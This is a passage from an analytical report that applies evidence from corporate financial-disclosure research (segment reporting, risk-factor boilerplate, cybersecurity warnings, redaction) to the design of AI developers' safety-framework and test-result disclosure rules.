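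China's rule stands out from the other reforms, probably because much of the disclosure it required was prediction. Filings and accounts mostly describe a period that has already ended, and readers can compare one year's figures with the next. It may take years to find out whether a research program will do what managers hope, and managers have good reason to sound hopeful. Such disclosures give analysts more to interpret but few new facts, so it makes sense that they would disagree more. Safety frameworks are similar, since they mostly describe what a developer intends to do. New York's requirement to describe each topic "in detail" could easily produce longer frameworks that make outsiders' forecasts no better, or worse, unless developers also report what they have already done.

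### Quantity and quality under IFRS 8

IFRS 8, the international standard on segments, took effect in 2009 and closely follows SFAS 131. Its predecessor required companies to base their segments on their internal structure, but allowed an exception if that structure didn't reflect their "risks and returns". IFRS 8 removed this exception and cut the number of figures that companies had to give for each segment, so many of them reported more segments but gave less information about each.

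Bugeja, Czernkowski and Moran (2015), in *The impact of the management approach on segment reporting*, followed 1,617 Australian companies through the change. Of those that had reported one segment, 16% began to report several, and 19% of those with several added more. Analysts' forecasts became neither more accurate nor more alike. Bugeja and colleagues think analysts may already have known about the new segments, or that analysts covered too few of the companies for the study to detect an effect. But a 2018 study by Aboud, Roberts and Zalata found that forecast errors fell in European countries that enforce accounting standards strictly, according to Al-Aamri, Hussain and colleagues in *The importance of broker size in determining the utility of IFRS8 segment*.

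Counting segments or figures measures the quantity of disclosure, but its quality depends on whether the breakdown separates things that really differ. Suppose a developer tests two models on equal numbers of easy and hard hacking tasks. The first solves 95% of the easy tasks and 5% of the hard ones, and the second solves half of each. Both score 50% overall. The developer could break the score down by programming language, publish ten figures for each model, and still hide this difference, while separate scores for easy and hard tasks would show it with only two.

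André, Filip and Moldovan (2014), in *The Interplay between Segment Disclosure Quantity and Quality*, measured quantity and quality separately for 270 large European companies in 2009. They measured quantity by counting the kinds of figure a company gave for its segments, such as sales, profit and assets. Like Ettredge and colleagues, they measured quality by the gap in profitability between a company's segments, adjusted for the normal gap between those industries. A company that combines a very profitable business with a weak one in the same segment will show a smaller gap. The correlation between quantity and quality was only 4%, which could easily be due to chance. The amount of detail a company gave about its segments therefore didn't indicate whether it had drawn them sensibly.

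The standard requires a profit figure for each segment and lists about a dozen others that companies should give if their top decision maker regularly reviews them. André and colleagues compared 132 companies that gave between 9 and 14 kinds of figure with 63 that gave fewer and 75 that gave more. Analysts' forecasts were most accurate for the middle group. For the companies that gave fewer, the error was larger than the middle group's by about 3% of actual earnings, when the average error in the whole sample was 16%.

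Quality had a simpler relationship with accuracy. Forecasts were better by about 2% of earnings for companies with high-quality segments than for those with average-quality segments, while low quality made no clear difference. Within the middle group, though, forecasts were worse for companies with low-quality segments, and high quality brought no clear gain. The evidence therefore suggests that forecasts are better when segments are of higher quality, but it doesn't show whether the improvement comes between low and average quality or between average and high.

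Quality is also easier to reduce without anyone noticing. A reader can see at once that a company has stopped reporting segment assets, but not that it has moved a profitable product from one segment to another. In the middle group, companies that spent more on research tended to have lower-quality segments, though the evidence is fairly weak. André and colleagues think such companies give the expected number of figures but protect their secrets by making the segments less informative. A disclosure rule that specifies only how many evaluations to report would encourage AI developers to do the same.

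### Why detailed reports can look harmful

André and colleagues suggest that analysts may have felt overloaded by the longest reports, or may have thought the extra figures were meant to hide poor ones. Alternatively, companies may disclose more when they are hard to forecast. In the study's data, companies that had recently made acquisitions gave more figures, perhaps because they had more to explain.

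If companies disclose more detail because they are hard to forecast, a simple comparison can make helpful detail look harmful. Suppose detailed disclosure would cut forecast errors by a tenth at any company, but only companies that are hard to forecast provide it. Without the detail, analysts would miss by 20% at those companies and by 10% at the others. The detail reduces the 20% to 18%. Someone comparing the two groups would conclude that detail adds eight percentage points to the error, although it removes two. Researchers can adjust for the reasons they can measure, such as size or recent losses, but managers may know about difficulties that don't appear in the data.

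The same problem affects Gutsche and Rif (2018), in *The Shortcomings of Segment Reporting and their Impact on Analysts' Earnings Forecasts*. They studied American companies with more than one segment from 2009 to 2016, and measured how concentrated each company's revenue was:

$$H = \sum_i \left(\frac{r_i}{R}\right)^2$$

where $r_i$ is the revenue of segment *i* and *R* is the company's total. A company with two equal segments has an *H* of 0.5. If it splits each of them in half, *H* falls to 0.25. Analysts' errors were smaller at companies with a higher *H*, which Gutsche and Rif interpret as a sign that segment data are too flawed to help.

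But *H* depends on how diverse a company is as well as how detailed its report is. A company that earns 90% of its revenue from one business and 10% from another has an *H* of 0.82 even if it reports fully and candidly, and it is probably easier to forecast than a company with four equal businesses. The result held when Gutsche and Rif compared each company with itself in other years, which removes lasting differences between companies. Changes over time can still mislead, because a company that buys a business in an unfamiliar industry gains a segment and becomes harder to predict at the same time.

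Gutsche and Rif have better evidence for their complaint about flawed data. They calculated each company's overall profitability from its segment figures and compared it with the profitability in its main accounts. Analysts' errors were larger when the two differed more. This is still a correlation, but it suggests a simple check that AI disclosure rules could include. If a developer reports how it splits its computing between training, research and customers, it should also report the total and explain any difference between that total and the sum of the parts.

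Other studies find that forecast errors are smaller when companies report more segments. Berger and Hann found this for SFAS 131, and Al-Aamri and colleagues found it for large British companies. A regulator could settle the question by randomly assigning how much detail each company must disclose, as the SEC did with access to filings. There are too few frontier developers to do this, but the European AI Office could in principle show the full reports it receives to a random half of a vetted panel, give the other half only the public summaries, and compare the accuracy of their forecasts.

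A moderate amount of detail may also work best for purely statistical reasons. *Income Statement Expense Disaggregation* (Blann and Moon, 2025) describes a 1996 study by Fairfield, Sweeney and Yohn that used a statistical model to predict companies' return on equity at five levels of detail, from a single figure to ten items. Four items gave the best forecasts. Because a model made the forecasts, reader fatigue or distraction can't explain this result.

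One possible reason is that a forecaster has to estimate from past cases how much weight each item deserves, and each estimate adds some error. For a standard regression with *k* items and *n* past cases, where *n* is much larger than *k*, the expected squared error of a new forecast is roughly

$$\sigma_k^2\left(1 + \frac{k}{n}\right)$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the error that would remain if the forecaster knew the right weights. Suppose going from four items to ten cuts $\sigma_k^2$ from 1 to 0.97. With 100 past cases, the expected error is 1.04 with four items and 1.07 with ten, so the extra items do harm. With 1,000 cases, it is 1.00 with four and 0.98 with ten. The ten-item version becomes the better one at about 190 cases.

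Outsiders forecasting frontier models have far fewer comparable cases than that, and developers often change their tests between models. Outsiders would usually do better to pick a few figures in advance, or combine many scores into one or two averages, than to estimate each score's weight from a small sample. This doesn't justify withholding the other scores, because different forecasters need different ones.

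### Who gains from the extra detail

Averages across all analysts can hide the fact that a reform helped only some of them. Al-Aamri and colleagues looked at 35,563 forecasts for 83 large British companies, made in the two years before and the two years after each company adopted IFRS 8. They separated the 20 largest brokers from more than 200 smaller ones. The average error was 0.78% of the share price. Their estimates of what raised or lowered it, in percentage points of the share price, were:

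| | Small brokers | Large brokers |
|---|---|---|
| Company has adopted IFRS 8 | −0.01 (not significant) | −0.14 |
| Each additional segment | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Segment profit matches a figure in the main accounts | −0.35 | −0.37 |
| Sales broken down to roughly country level | −0.21 | −0.20 |
| Segments are lines of business | +0.17 | +0.04 (not significant) |

Large brokers' forecasts improved by almost a fifth of the average error after the switch, while small brokers' forecasts didn't improve. The size of the improvement is less certain than you might expect from the number of forecasts, because many analysts forecast the same company in the same year and one surprise can make all their forecasts wrong. The contrast between large and small brokers is more convincing, since both groups forecast the same large companies.

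Al-Aamri and colleagues think that large brokers gained more because they had better access to managers and employed their own economists and support staff. IFRS 8 segments follow a company's internal structure, which is easier to understand for an analyst who has discussed it with managers. The study has no direct measure of access, and large brokers may have gained more because they hire better analysts. But the last row of the table supports the access explanation. When companies defined segments by line of business, analysts at small brokers did worse and analysts at large brokers didn't. Everyone knows what a country is, but the company decides what a line of business called "Solutions" includes.

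The table also shows how a reform can offset the benefit of more detail by making segment profits less consistent with the main accounts. After the switch, the average company reported 8.3 segments instead of 7.1, which by these estimates would have lowered the error by about 0.04 points. But the share of companies whose segment profit matched a figure in the main accounts fell from 45% to 33%, which would have raised the error by about the same amount. The number of different figures per segment had no detectable effect on either group's accuracy.

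Analysts' forecast errors were larger for companies that adopted IFRS 8 early, by more than 0.6 points at both kinds of broker. Al-Aamri and colleagues suggest that analysts needed time to learn how to use the new segment disclosures. If so, forecast accuracy in the first year after a new AI disclosure rule may understate the rule's eventual value, and a government that judged the rule on that year alone could drop it too soon.

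Most outsiders who forecast AI risk have fewer resources than even a small broker. A legislator's aide or an amateur forecaster can't phone a developer to ask what it counts as an "autonomy" test, while a well-connected evaluation group often can. If developers define all the categories, more detail will mainly help the people who already know the most. Evidence from EDGAR suggests that free access helps readers with few resources, but the British results suggest that access isn't enough when those readers can't interpret what they find.

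Outsiders with few resources would probably gain most from categories that mean the same thing at every developer, such as results on a public set of tests run under stated conditions. Figures that reconcile with a published total would probably help them second most. In the British study, the equivalents were sales by country and profit figures that matched the published total, and both helped small brokers about as much as large ones. A developer's own categories can still be informative, but each should come with a short definition and an example of what it includes.

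### The new American expense rules

The next evidence on how much detail helps will come from two American accounting standards on expenses. The first, Accounting Standards Update (ASU) 2023-07, took effect for the 2024 financial year. It makes companies report, for each segment, the significant expenses that their top decision maker regularly sees, even if they have only one segment. SFAS 131 had not required most of these expenses, so an analyst could see that a segment's profit had fallen but not which cost had risen.

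The second, ASU 2024-03, makes companies break down the large expense lines in their main accounts, such as the cost of goods sold (which includes materials and factory wages) and overheads (selling, general and administrative expenses). In an example the FASB published with the rule, three lines become 17 components. The rule applies to financial years that begin after December 15, 2026, so companies with calendar-year accounts will publish their first full breakdowns in early 2028.

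Investors had told the FASB that more detailed breakdowns were their top priority. Dennis Beresford, a former chair of the board, was "not sure how analysts and investors would use this added information". Blann and Moon investigated his doubt by studying companies that already broke down their expenses voluntarily, using 17,071 company-years between 2007 and 2020. They counted how many components of each expense a company disclosed and compared that count with the accuracy of analysts' forecasts.

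Forecasts were more accurate, and analysts agreed more, when companies gave more detail on the cost of goods sold. Detail on overheads had no such benefit. Blann and Moon link this to how well the components predict future earnings, which varies within the cost of goods sold but mostly doesn't within overheads. For example, a restaurant chain's rent is fairly stable in the short term, but its wage bill can change with the labor market, so a forecaster benefits from seeing them separately. Separating costs that always have the same implications for next year's earnings would only make the report longer.

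Companies chose whether to provide this detail, so the comparison has the same weakness as comparisons of segment reports. Blann and Moon reduce the problem by also checking revenue forecasts. Detail on the cost of goods sold went with better forecasts of expenses but had no detectable link with forecasts of revenue, as we would expect if analysts were using the detail. If companies that disclose more were simply easier to forecast, analysts should have predicted their revenue better too. Researchers could apply the same check to AI. A new breakdown of cyberattack tests should improve forecasts of cyber capabilities, but if forecasts of a developer's biology scores improve just as much, something else is probably responsible.

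They also found that the details on the cost of goods sold that were most useful to analysts tended to fall outside the main categories that ASU 2024-03 names, although details on inventory and manufacturing helped too. Companies presumably chose to disclose those items because the items mattered in their particular business. A company with a compulsory list to fill in may stop volunteering anything else. An AI rule with a fixed list of tests carries the same risk, because a developer may be the first to notice that its model can do something no standard test covers. Requiring developers to report any unlisted test that changed their own assessment of a model's risk would preserve some of that information.

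By 2020, almost 90% of the companies in the sample broke down at least one of the two expenses, but few covered all the categories that the new rule names. From 2028, researchers will therefore be able to compare companies that had to add a lot of detail with companies that had to add little, much as Berger and Hann did for SFAS 131. They can use Blann and Moon's data to identify the two groups. AI researchers could prepare for a similar comparison by recording outsiders' forecasts and each developer's existing disclosures before the New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

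## Text studies of generic wording and incomplete compliance

Segment and expense rules require companies to publish figures, but the new AI laws mostly require developers to provide written descriptions. The closest parallel in company reporting is the "risk factors" section of the 10-K, the annual report that American listed companies file with the SEC. Since 2005 companies have had to describe their most significant risks there, but they don't have to give figures. Critics complain that companies fill the section with boilerplate, generic wording that satisfies a rule and would fit almost any company.

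### Measuring boilerplate

To measure boilerplate, Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, used a computer to find four-word phrases that were extremely common across all companies' reports for the same year, then counted the words in every sentence that contained one. They measured year-to-year repetition, or "stickiness", with eight-word phrases that a company had already used in its previous report.

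Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, measured specificity instead. Their program counted names of people, places and organizations, percentages, sums of money, dates and times, then divided the total by the number of words. The average risk section had about five such items per hundred words. Accounting students also rated 94 risk sections by hand, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with the program's scores. The two rankings were therefore broadly similar, but the ratings and scores often differed for a particular section.

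Here is how that count would apply to three invented sentences from a developer about the risk of its model helping hackers.

| Invented sentence | Specific items per 100 words |
|---|---|
| "Our models may be able to assist with cyberattacks, and our safeguards may not prevent all misuse." | 0 |
| "In March 2026, with its safeguards off, the model completed 35% of our network-intrusion tests, up from 15% for the previous model in September 2025." | 16 |
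| "On March 3, 2026, our offices in London and San Francisco reaffirmed our 100% commitment to safety." | 24 |

The sentence about test results is the only one that would help a forecaster, but the one about office locations gets the highest score. If the developer had written "14 of 40 tests" instead of "35%", the program would have missed the figure. The count is useful for comparing thousands of reports whose writers aren't trying to raise it, but it would make a poor legal standard.

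If every developer filled in the same form, a measure of boilerplate based on shared phrases would include the form's labels, even though those labels would make the answers easier to compare.

### What risk sections tell investors

Risk sections contain some information. Earlier studies that Hope and colleagues summarize found that companies with more debt write more about the risks of debt. Companies that use more risk-related words also later have more volatile share prices, even after researchers adjust for past volatility. Updates seem to contain bad news. *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* found that companies that updated their risk factors had lower share returns around the filing date than companies that didn't.

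Hope and colleagues tested whether specific wording helps forecasters, using reports from the bank Morgan Stanley. Since 2007 the bank has required its analysts to give main, optimistic and pessimistic estimates of what a share will be worth in a year. Analysts who understand a company's risks should leave a wide range between the pessimistic and optimistic estimates when the price is likely to end up far from the main one. The researchers compared 260 cases in which the company's risk section was in the most specific fifth with 367 in the least specific fifth. The width of the range reliably predicted how far the price ended up from the main estimate only in the most specific group. The main estimates in that group also tended to be closer to the outcome.

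This is encouraging, but it comes from one bank. Companies also choose their own wording, and a business that is easy to understand may be easy both to describe in specific terms and to forecast.

Hope and colleagues have a better check for a separate finding, that share prices move more when a company files a more specific report. They compared price movements from 2001 to 2004 with the wording of risk sections filed in 2006, which investors could not yet have read, and found no link. Specificity therefore probably isn't a stand-in for some lasting feature of the company. The effect is small, though. A typical increase in specificity went with an extra price movement of 0.08 percentage points, compared with an average movement of 4%. Sums of money and dates accounted for most of this, while names of people, places and organizations had no clear effect.

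Specific wording can also change people's judgments without making them more accurate. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments* reports experiments in which specific descriptions of what might cause a risk made people more willing to invest, because the uncertainty felt more knowable. A detailed account of how a model might go wrong could reassure outsiders in the same way.

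Dyer and colleagues examined 75,991 annual reports from 1996 to 2013 and found that they became longer and more generic. The median length rose from 23,000 words to nearly 50,000, while the amount of boilerplate and repeated text tripled. Almost all of the growth came from three topics that new rules had covered: the fair value of assets, internal controls and risk factors. Companies to which a rule was less relevant often responded with especially generic text. Miller (2017), in *Discussion of "The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, warns against drawing strong conclusions from any single result in the study. Still, the pattern suggests that AI developers may write generic text if a law makes them describe their protection against a danger that their models don't yet pose.

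Changes stand out when most of the text is repeated from one version to the next. Economists found that changes to the text of a company's annual report strongly predicted its later share price, although investors barely reacted at first, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Why You Should Read Those Boring 10-K Filings* (2018). Outsiders could use software to compare successive versions of a developer's safety framework, and might learn more from one deleted sentence than from the rest of the document.

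### Predicting cyberattacks from companies' warnings

Cybersecurity offers the closest test of whether written warnings help outsiders forecast harm, because companies describe their risk of being hacked and some are later hacked.

In October 2011, SEC staff issued guidance on when companies should disclose cybersecurity risk. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2011) explained that companies should describe their own risks and avoid boilerplate, but didn't have to give details that would compromise their security. Many companies responded by mentioning the risk for the first time. Florackis, Louca and colleagues (2020) report in *Cybersecurity Risk* that the share of American listed companies discussing it rose from 39% in 2010 to more than 66% in 2012 and about 90% in 2018.

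Mentions of cybersecurity risk became less informative as more companies made them. Li, No and Wang (2018), in *SEC's cybersecurity disclosure guidance and disclosed cybersecurity risk factors*, found that before the SEC's guidance, companies that disclosed a cybersecurity risk were more likely to report an incident later, but after it the link was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that the guidance may have led companies to disclose the risk regardless of its size.

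Suppose that 400 of 1,000 companies have a 2% chance of a breach each year and the other 600 have a 0.5% chance. At first only the 400 riskier companies mention the risk, so a company that mentions it is four times as likely to suffer a breach as one that doesn't. Then a regulator issues guidance, and 500 of the safer companies start to mention it too. The average chance among companies that mention the risk falls to 1.17%, while the chance among companies that don't mention it stays at 0.5%. Knowing which companies mention the risk still improves a forecaster's expected Brier score, but by 93% less than before the guidance, even though no company has written anything false. If every company had to mention the risk, the improvement would be zero.

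The evidence for such a decline is only suggestive. A link can lose statistical significance without becoming much weaker. Li and colleagues also counted incidents that became public, so candid companies may have been more likely both to warn of breaches and to report them. They also found that longer warnings were related to later incidents, so readers could still learn something from what companies wrote.

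Florackis and colleagues tried to extract that information. They collected the sentences about cybersecurity from each company's risk section and counted how often each of 3,210 word roots appeared. They then compared each company's text with the earlier warnings of companies that hackers had attacked in the past year. If $a_w$ and $b_w$ are the number of times that two texts use the word *w*, their similarity is

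$$\frac{\sum_w a_w b_w}{\sqrt{\sum_w a_w^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_w b_w^2}}$$

For example, if one text uses "breach" twice and "hacker" once, and another uses "breach" once and "hacker" twice, their similarity is 0.8. A company's risk score is its average similarity to the attacked companies.

Companies with high scores tended to admit that they had faced attacks or couldn't defend against every method, while those with low scores tended to call their protection adequate or mention cyberattacks only in passing. Wang used a different method in *Essays on information security from an economic perspective* and found a similar pattern, as warnings with action-oriented terms were less likely to be followed by a breach. So companies that sounded confident may have had some reason for their confidence.

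A one-unit rise in the standardized score increased the probability of an attack the following year by 93%. Attacks are rare, however. Florackis and colleagues identified 175 in a sample of about 35,000 company-years, a yearly chance of roughly 0.5%. A near doubling would mean that about ten of 1,000 companies suffer an attack in a year instead of five. An insurer could use that information to set prices, but nobody could use it to predict which company would be attacked next.

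Hackers also prefer large, technology-dependent companies, which write more about the risk. Florackis and colleagues still found the link after adjusting for size, industry, earlier attacks and other factors. They also found it for less prominent attacks, which they hadn't used to build the score. The adjustment for earlier attacks is important because *Is Cybersecurity Risk Factor Disclosure Informative?* (2023) found that companies expand their warnings after severe breaches. Without it, the score might just have identified companies already known to be vulnerable.

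It is less clear whether wording still predicts attacks now that nearly every company has a warning. Florackis and colleagues combined data from 2007 to 2018 and gave a score of zero to companies that didn't discuss the risk. Those companies made up 49% of the sample in 2011 but only 11% in 2018. Some of the score's predictive power may therefore come from the contrast between companies with and without a warning, a contrast that seems to have faded after the guidance. Repeating the test on only companies with warnings would help to settle this.

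One later test of the scores came in December 2020, when the software company SolarWinds revealed that attackers had used its products to reach its customers. Companies with higher scores were more likely to be among those customers, and their share prices did worse around the announcement. But using SolarWinds software is only a sign of exposure, and later research with a different measure of cyber risk found no clear pattern in share prices during the attack.

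Outsiders can also get this information from companies' quarterly calls with investors. Jamilov, Rey and Tahoun (2023), in *Anatomy of Cyber Risk*, measured how much companies in 85 countries discussed cyber risk on these calls and found that this predicted attacks too. Analysts on the calls can ask about whatever a company has left out.

According to *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Investments and the Cost of Capital*, companies still disclose little about their cybersecurity spending, although the SEC issued further guidance in 2018.

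Text analysis of this kind would be much harder for frontier AI. Florackis and colleagues could use dozens of major attacks and thousands of companies to identify wording typical of vulnerable companies. With only a handful of frontier developers, wording that seems to signal danger could easily be just one company's writing style. Outsiders would learn more from a few comparable figures, such as the success rate of attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

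### Why companies keep writing boilerplate

Companies have legal reasons to stay generic. American law protects a company's forecasts from some shareholder lawsuits if "meaningful" warnings accompany them, and the compulsory risk factors may count as such warnings, as Huang, Shen and Zang point out in *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005* (2018). The congressional report on the law said boilerplate wouldn't be enough, but judges don't seem to have applied this consistently. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018) examined court rulings and found that judges were less likely to fault a risk section if it was longer and less specific.

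One likely reason is that a specific warning covers fewer possible problems. Some judges also seem to treat length as a sign of substance. One judge who dismissed a case against Motorola remarked that the company's risk factors extended "beyond eight pages".

The SEC's staff were also less likely to question a risk section if its wording resembled that of other companies in the industry, perhaps because reviewers who specialize in an industry come to see its usual wording as adequate. A regulator that compares AI developers' frameworks only with each other could likewise fail to question inadequate wording because it is common.

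### Missing figures and letters from the SEC

Requiring figures doesn't guarantee that companies will provide them. Under SFAS 131, a company must report each segment's revenue and profit, but it must report items such as depreciation only if its top decision maker regularly reviews or receives them. Cheng and Wang's *Hidden Figures* found that, from 2000 to 2020, American companies with several segments left out items on the standard's list about half the time. These companies omitted total assets 21% of the time and capital spending 31%.

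Many of these omissions may be legal, since outsiders can't tell what a chief executive reads. But Christine Botosan, by then a member of the FASB, noted that some companies might tailor their internal reports to avoid disclosure.

To see whether the omissions mattered, Cheng and Wang matched each company with single-business companies in the same industries. When industry news moved those single-business companies' share prices, the share prices of companies with many omissions took longer to follow. Trading on this delay would have earned an abnormal return of about 1.06% a month. Analysts also disagreed more about companies with more omissions. Neither problem appeared at well-governed companies, which suggests that the items those companies left out were unimportant.

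In 2009 the FASB reorganized its standards to make them clearer and easier to find. Companies with more to protect from competitors then omitted fewer segment items, and the delay before their share prices reflected new information shrank more than it did for other companies. Clearer rules may therefore improve compliance even when what companies must disclose stays the same.

For AI, a rule should decide which test results must be disclosed by something outsiders or auditors can check, such as whether the developer ran the test. If it required only the results that the developer's executives regularly see, executives could avoid disclosing a result by not asking for it.

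The SEC also writes to individual companies when it thinks their reports are deficient. Between August 2004 and July 2007, it sent 1,392 letters about segment reporting, and about half questioned whether a company had reported enough segments. Companies that revised their reports or promised to do so then reported more segments. Analysts' forecasts for these companies also became more accurate and closer to one another, compared with forecasts for companies that hadn't received a letter.

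This is the most direct evidence that enforcement can improve forecasts. But the SEC didn't choose companies at random. If it tended to write to companies going through an unusually confusing period, forecasts about them might have improved anyway.

### Scoring AI safety frameworks

AI developers' safety frameworks share many weaknesses with risk factors. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in the SaferAI study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each score, the researchers gave supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so readers can check their judgments.

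The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", which is the score a company would get if it copied the best commitment that any of the twelve had made on each criterion:

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
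| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The wording matters more to forecasters than the total scores. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no explanation of how to measure them. Under most frameworks, the company "may consider" important steps such as a pause in development, or would take them "as appropriate". Such wording does little to help outsiders predict whether a developer will delay a dangerous model, because the developer could release the model or hold it back without contradicting its framework.

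Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation. California's requirement that developers justify material changes should make such weakening easier to notice, though the justifications may also be boilerplate.

The law may also encourage vagueness. As Stelling and colleagues point out, California's fines apply to a developer that violates its own framework. A regulator can tell whether a developer kept a promise to pause when a model completes half of a set of intrusion tests, but it is almost impossible to prove that a developer broke a promise to "consider appropriate action". Unless the law also sets a minimum level of detail, developers take on more legal risk by making specific commitments.

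The scores have several limitations. The study acknowledges that they depend on subjective judgment, that a company may not do what it has written, and that the criteria measure whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. SaferAI's researchers had also helped devise the standard they scored companies against. A developer could also gain points by describing its audit committee without telling outsiders anything about its next model.

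In a more relevant test, forecasters would read each framework and predict what the developer will do, such as whether it will delay a release or add a safeguard after a worrying test result. Researchers could then check whether predictions were more accurate for frameworks with higher scores. With twelve companies, a correlation would have to be at least about 0.58 to be unlikely to be due to chance, so researchers would need to collect predictions over several years. They could also use the 2025 scores as a baseline for judging the frameworks that developers now publish under California's law.

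### Figures, templates or enforcement

Required figures seem to be the best first defense against boilerplate. A developer can write three pages about its "robust evaluation process" without revealing anything, but not if it must report the percentage of tests a model completed. Developers can still define the figures in flattering ways, as companies did with segment profit.

A fixed template can limit that freedom. It could have a row for each standard test, with columns for the score, the number of attempts, the tools available and whether safeguards were on. Developers would have to mark any test they skipped as "not run". They would also need space to describe dangers that the template doesn't cover, and some of that text would probably still be boilerplate.

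Enforcement is still necessary, but a template would make it much easier. Judging whether a long framework is too vague takes expertise, and the record of judges and SEC reviewers suggests that even professionals do it badly. Almost anyone can see that a row in a template is blank, so a regulator with few technical staff could write to every developer that left one blank and publish the letter and the reply.

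## Commercial harm from disclosure and how companies respond

A template that helps forecasters quickly compare developers' test results also helps rivals do so. The fullest statement of this objection comes from a lawsuit over AB 2013, a California law that makes developers of generative AI publish a summary of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI asked a federal court to block the law, arguing in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that companies are unlikely to invest in new products if they can't protect the methods behind them. A model trained on data that rivals lack can do things theirs can't, so developers work hard to find such data and keep the sources secret. According to xAI, customers care how a model performs, not which datasets went into it, so the law gives competitors "a roadmap" but gives the public very little.

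Disclosing more detail about compute, tests and safeguards could likewise help rivals and attackers and make research less profitable. A remedy for one of these harms may do nothing for the others.

### Rivals, attackers and the return on research

In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) reviews the facts a developer could disclose before training a model. Rivals could use the expected compute to estimate the model's cost and capabilities. They could use the training dates to estimate when it will come out, and might change their own plans to release first.

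Information like this becomes less useful to rivals as it ages, so delaying disclosure protects the developer, and forecasters lose little. Suppose a developer's training compute grows about fourfold a year, but outsiders know only that it grows between threefold and fivefold. They can double a six-month-old figure and be within about 15% of the current one. By the time a rival sees that figure, it has probably missed its chance to release first.

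Delaying publication doesn't stop attackers if the weakness is still there when the developer publishes. Belfield suggests a developer could state publicly whether its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and give the details only to governments. Some secrets aren't worth much protection. The location of a computing cluster might help a saboteur, but Belfield points out that the largest clusters are increasingly hard to hide, partly because their power sources are often visible in satellite images.

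Mandatory disclosure can reduce the expected profit from research even before a rival reads anything. A company deciding whether to fund a three-year project considers whether it can keep the findings secret long enough to recover the cost. A short delay before disclosure may not be enough, and a long one helps only if the company trusts legislators not to shorten it. It is probably better to make developers disclose test results and let them keep their methods secret. An outsider who wants to predict cyberattacks needs to know that a model completed 60% of a set of hacking tasks, but doesn't need to know how it was trained to do so.

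### Secrets or embarrassments

Companies can also use commercial harm as an excuse for withholding information, a possibility Berger and Hann raised in 2007, according to *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke, 2019). The American segment data gave some support to companies' claims of commercial harm, since Botosan and Stanford found that the companies had hidden profitable businesses, not failing ones.

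Redactions provide more evidence on companies' motives for withholding information. Listed American companies must file their important contracts with the SEC, which has let them ask to redact sensitive terms such as prices. Verrecchia and Weber (2006), in *Redacted Disclosure*, found that companies in competitive industries were more likely to redact, which is consistent with protecting secrets from rivals. Loss-making companies were also more likely to redact, but that could be to protect themselves from competitors or to hide problems from shareholders, since struggling companies have more reason to do both.

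A study by Boone, Floros and Johnson is more favorable to the companies. According to Fei (2019), *Nondisclosure and analyst behavior*, the study found that companies that redacted contracts when they went public sold their shares at a larger discount but later performed better financially. Their later performance suggests that many of them did have information worth protecting.

An AI developer whose safeguards failed a test may want to hide the result because attackers could use it, because it is embarrassing, or both. An outsider who sees only that the result is missing can't tell why the developer withheld it.

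### Whether reporting rules reduce innovation

The best evidence on innovation comes from small European companies. EU rules make limited-liability companies publish their accounts, but each country can exempt private companies below a certain size. Exempt companies usually publish only a shortened balance sheet, so outsiders can't see their profits. Breuer and colleagues compared industries in up to 26 countries from 2000 to 2018. The share of companies that must report depends on how large companies in an industry tend to be and where the country sets its cut-off, so it varies for reasons that have little to do with innovation.

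When another 10% of an industry's companies had to report, the share of companies that innovated was 5% lower (for example, 38% instead of 40%). Profit margins and sales of products new to the market were also lower, which suggests that competitors and customers used what they learned from the accounts.

Total spending on innovation didn't fall, however. Breuer and colleagues found that it fell at the companies that had to report and rose at others that could learn from them, especially large ones. For example, if nine small companies each spend €1 million on innovation and a large one spends €91 million, the total is €100 million. If the small companies then halve their spending and the large one adds €4.5 million, the total is unchanged, although the average percentage change per company is a cut of about 45%.

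Germany had the same rules but barely enforced them until 2007. After enforcement began, total innovation spending did fall in the local markets where more companies were affected. The decline seems to have come mostly from niche markets with only one or two companies, where hardly anyone else could benefit from the information. Companies that had a local market to themselves also filed fewer patents.

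The harm is real, but it is unclear how much would carry over to AI. European accounts revealed which small businesses were profitable, often to much larger competitors. California's heavier duties fall only on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, so information would mostly flow from large companies to each other and to smaller ones. That could spread innovation more widely instead of concentrating it. But frontier developers would have to reveal facts about their technology, which may be more valuable to a rival than a profit figure.

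Some legislators would also welcome slower research. SB 27, a bill introduced in California on December 7, 2026, would limit the share of computing power that developers can use for AI research and development, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### What redaction costs outsiders

When a company redacts its contracts, investors seem to worry that others know more than they do. Share dealers buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and they widen this gap if they fear trading with someone better informed. Verrecchia and Weber found that when companies redacted, the part of the gap that reflects this fear was larger and investors traded the shares less. According to Fei, the study's sample was a limited set of small companies from 2001.

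Fei's own study addresses forecasting more directly. It matched companies that had redacted contracts since May 2008 with similar companies that hadn't. More analysts covered the companies that redacted, but their earnings forecasts were less accurate and they disagreed more. Investors also reacted more strongly to analysts' reports on those companies. Redaction apparently increased demand for private research, but the research didn't fully replace the missing information. Companies that redact may be harder to forecast anyway, and matching can't rule this out.

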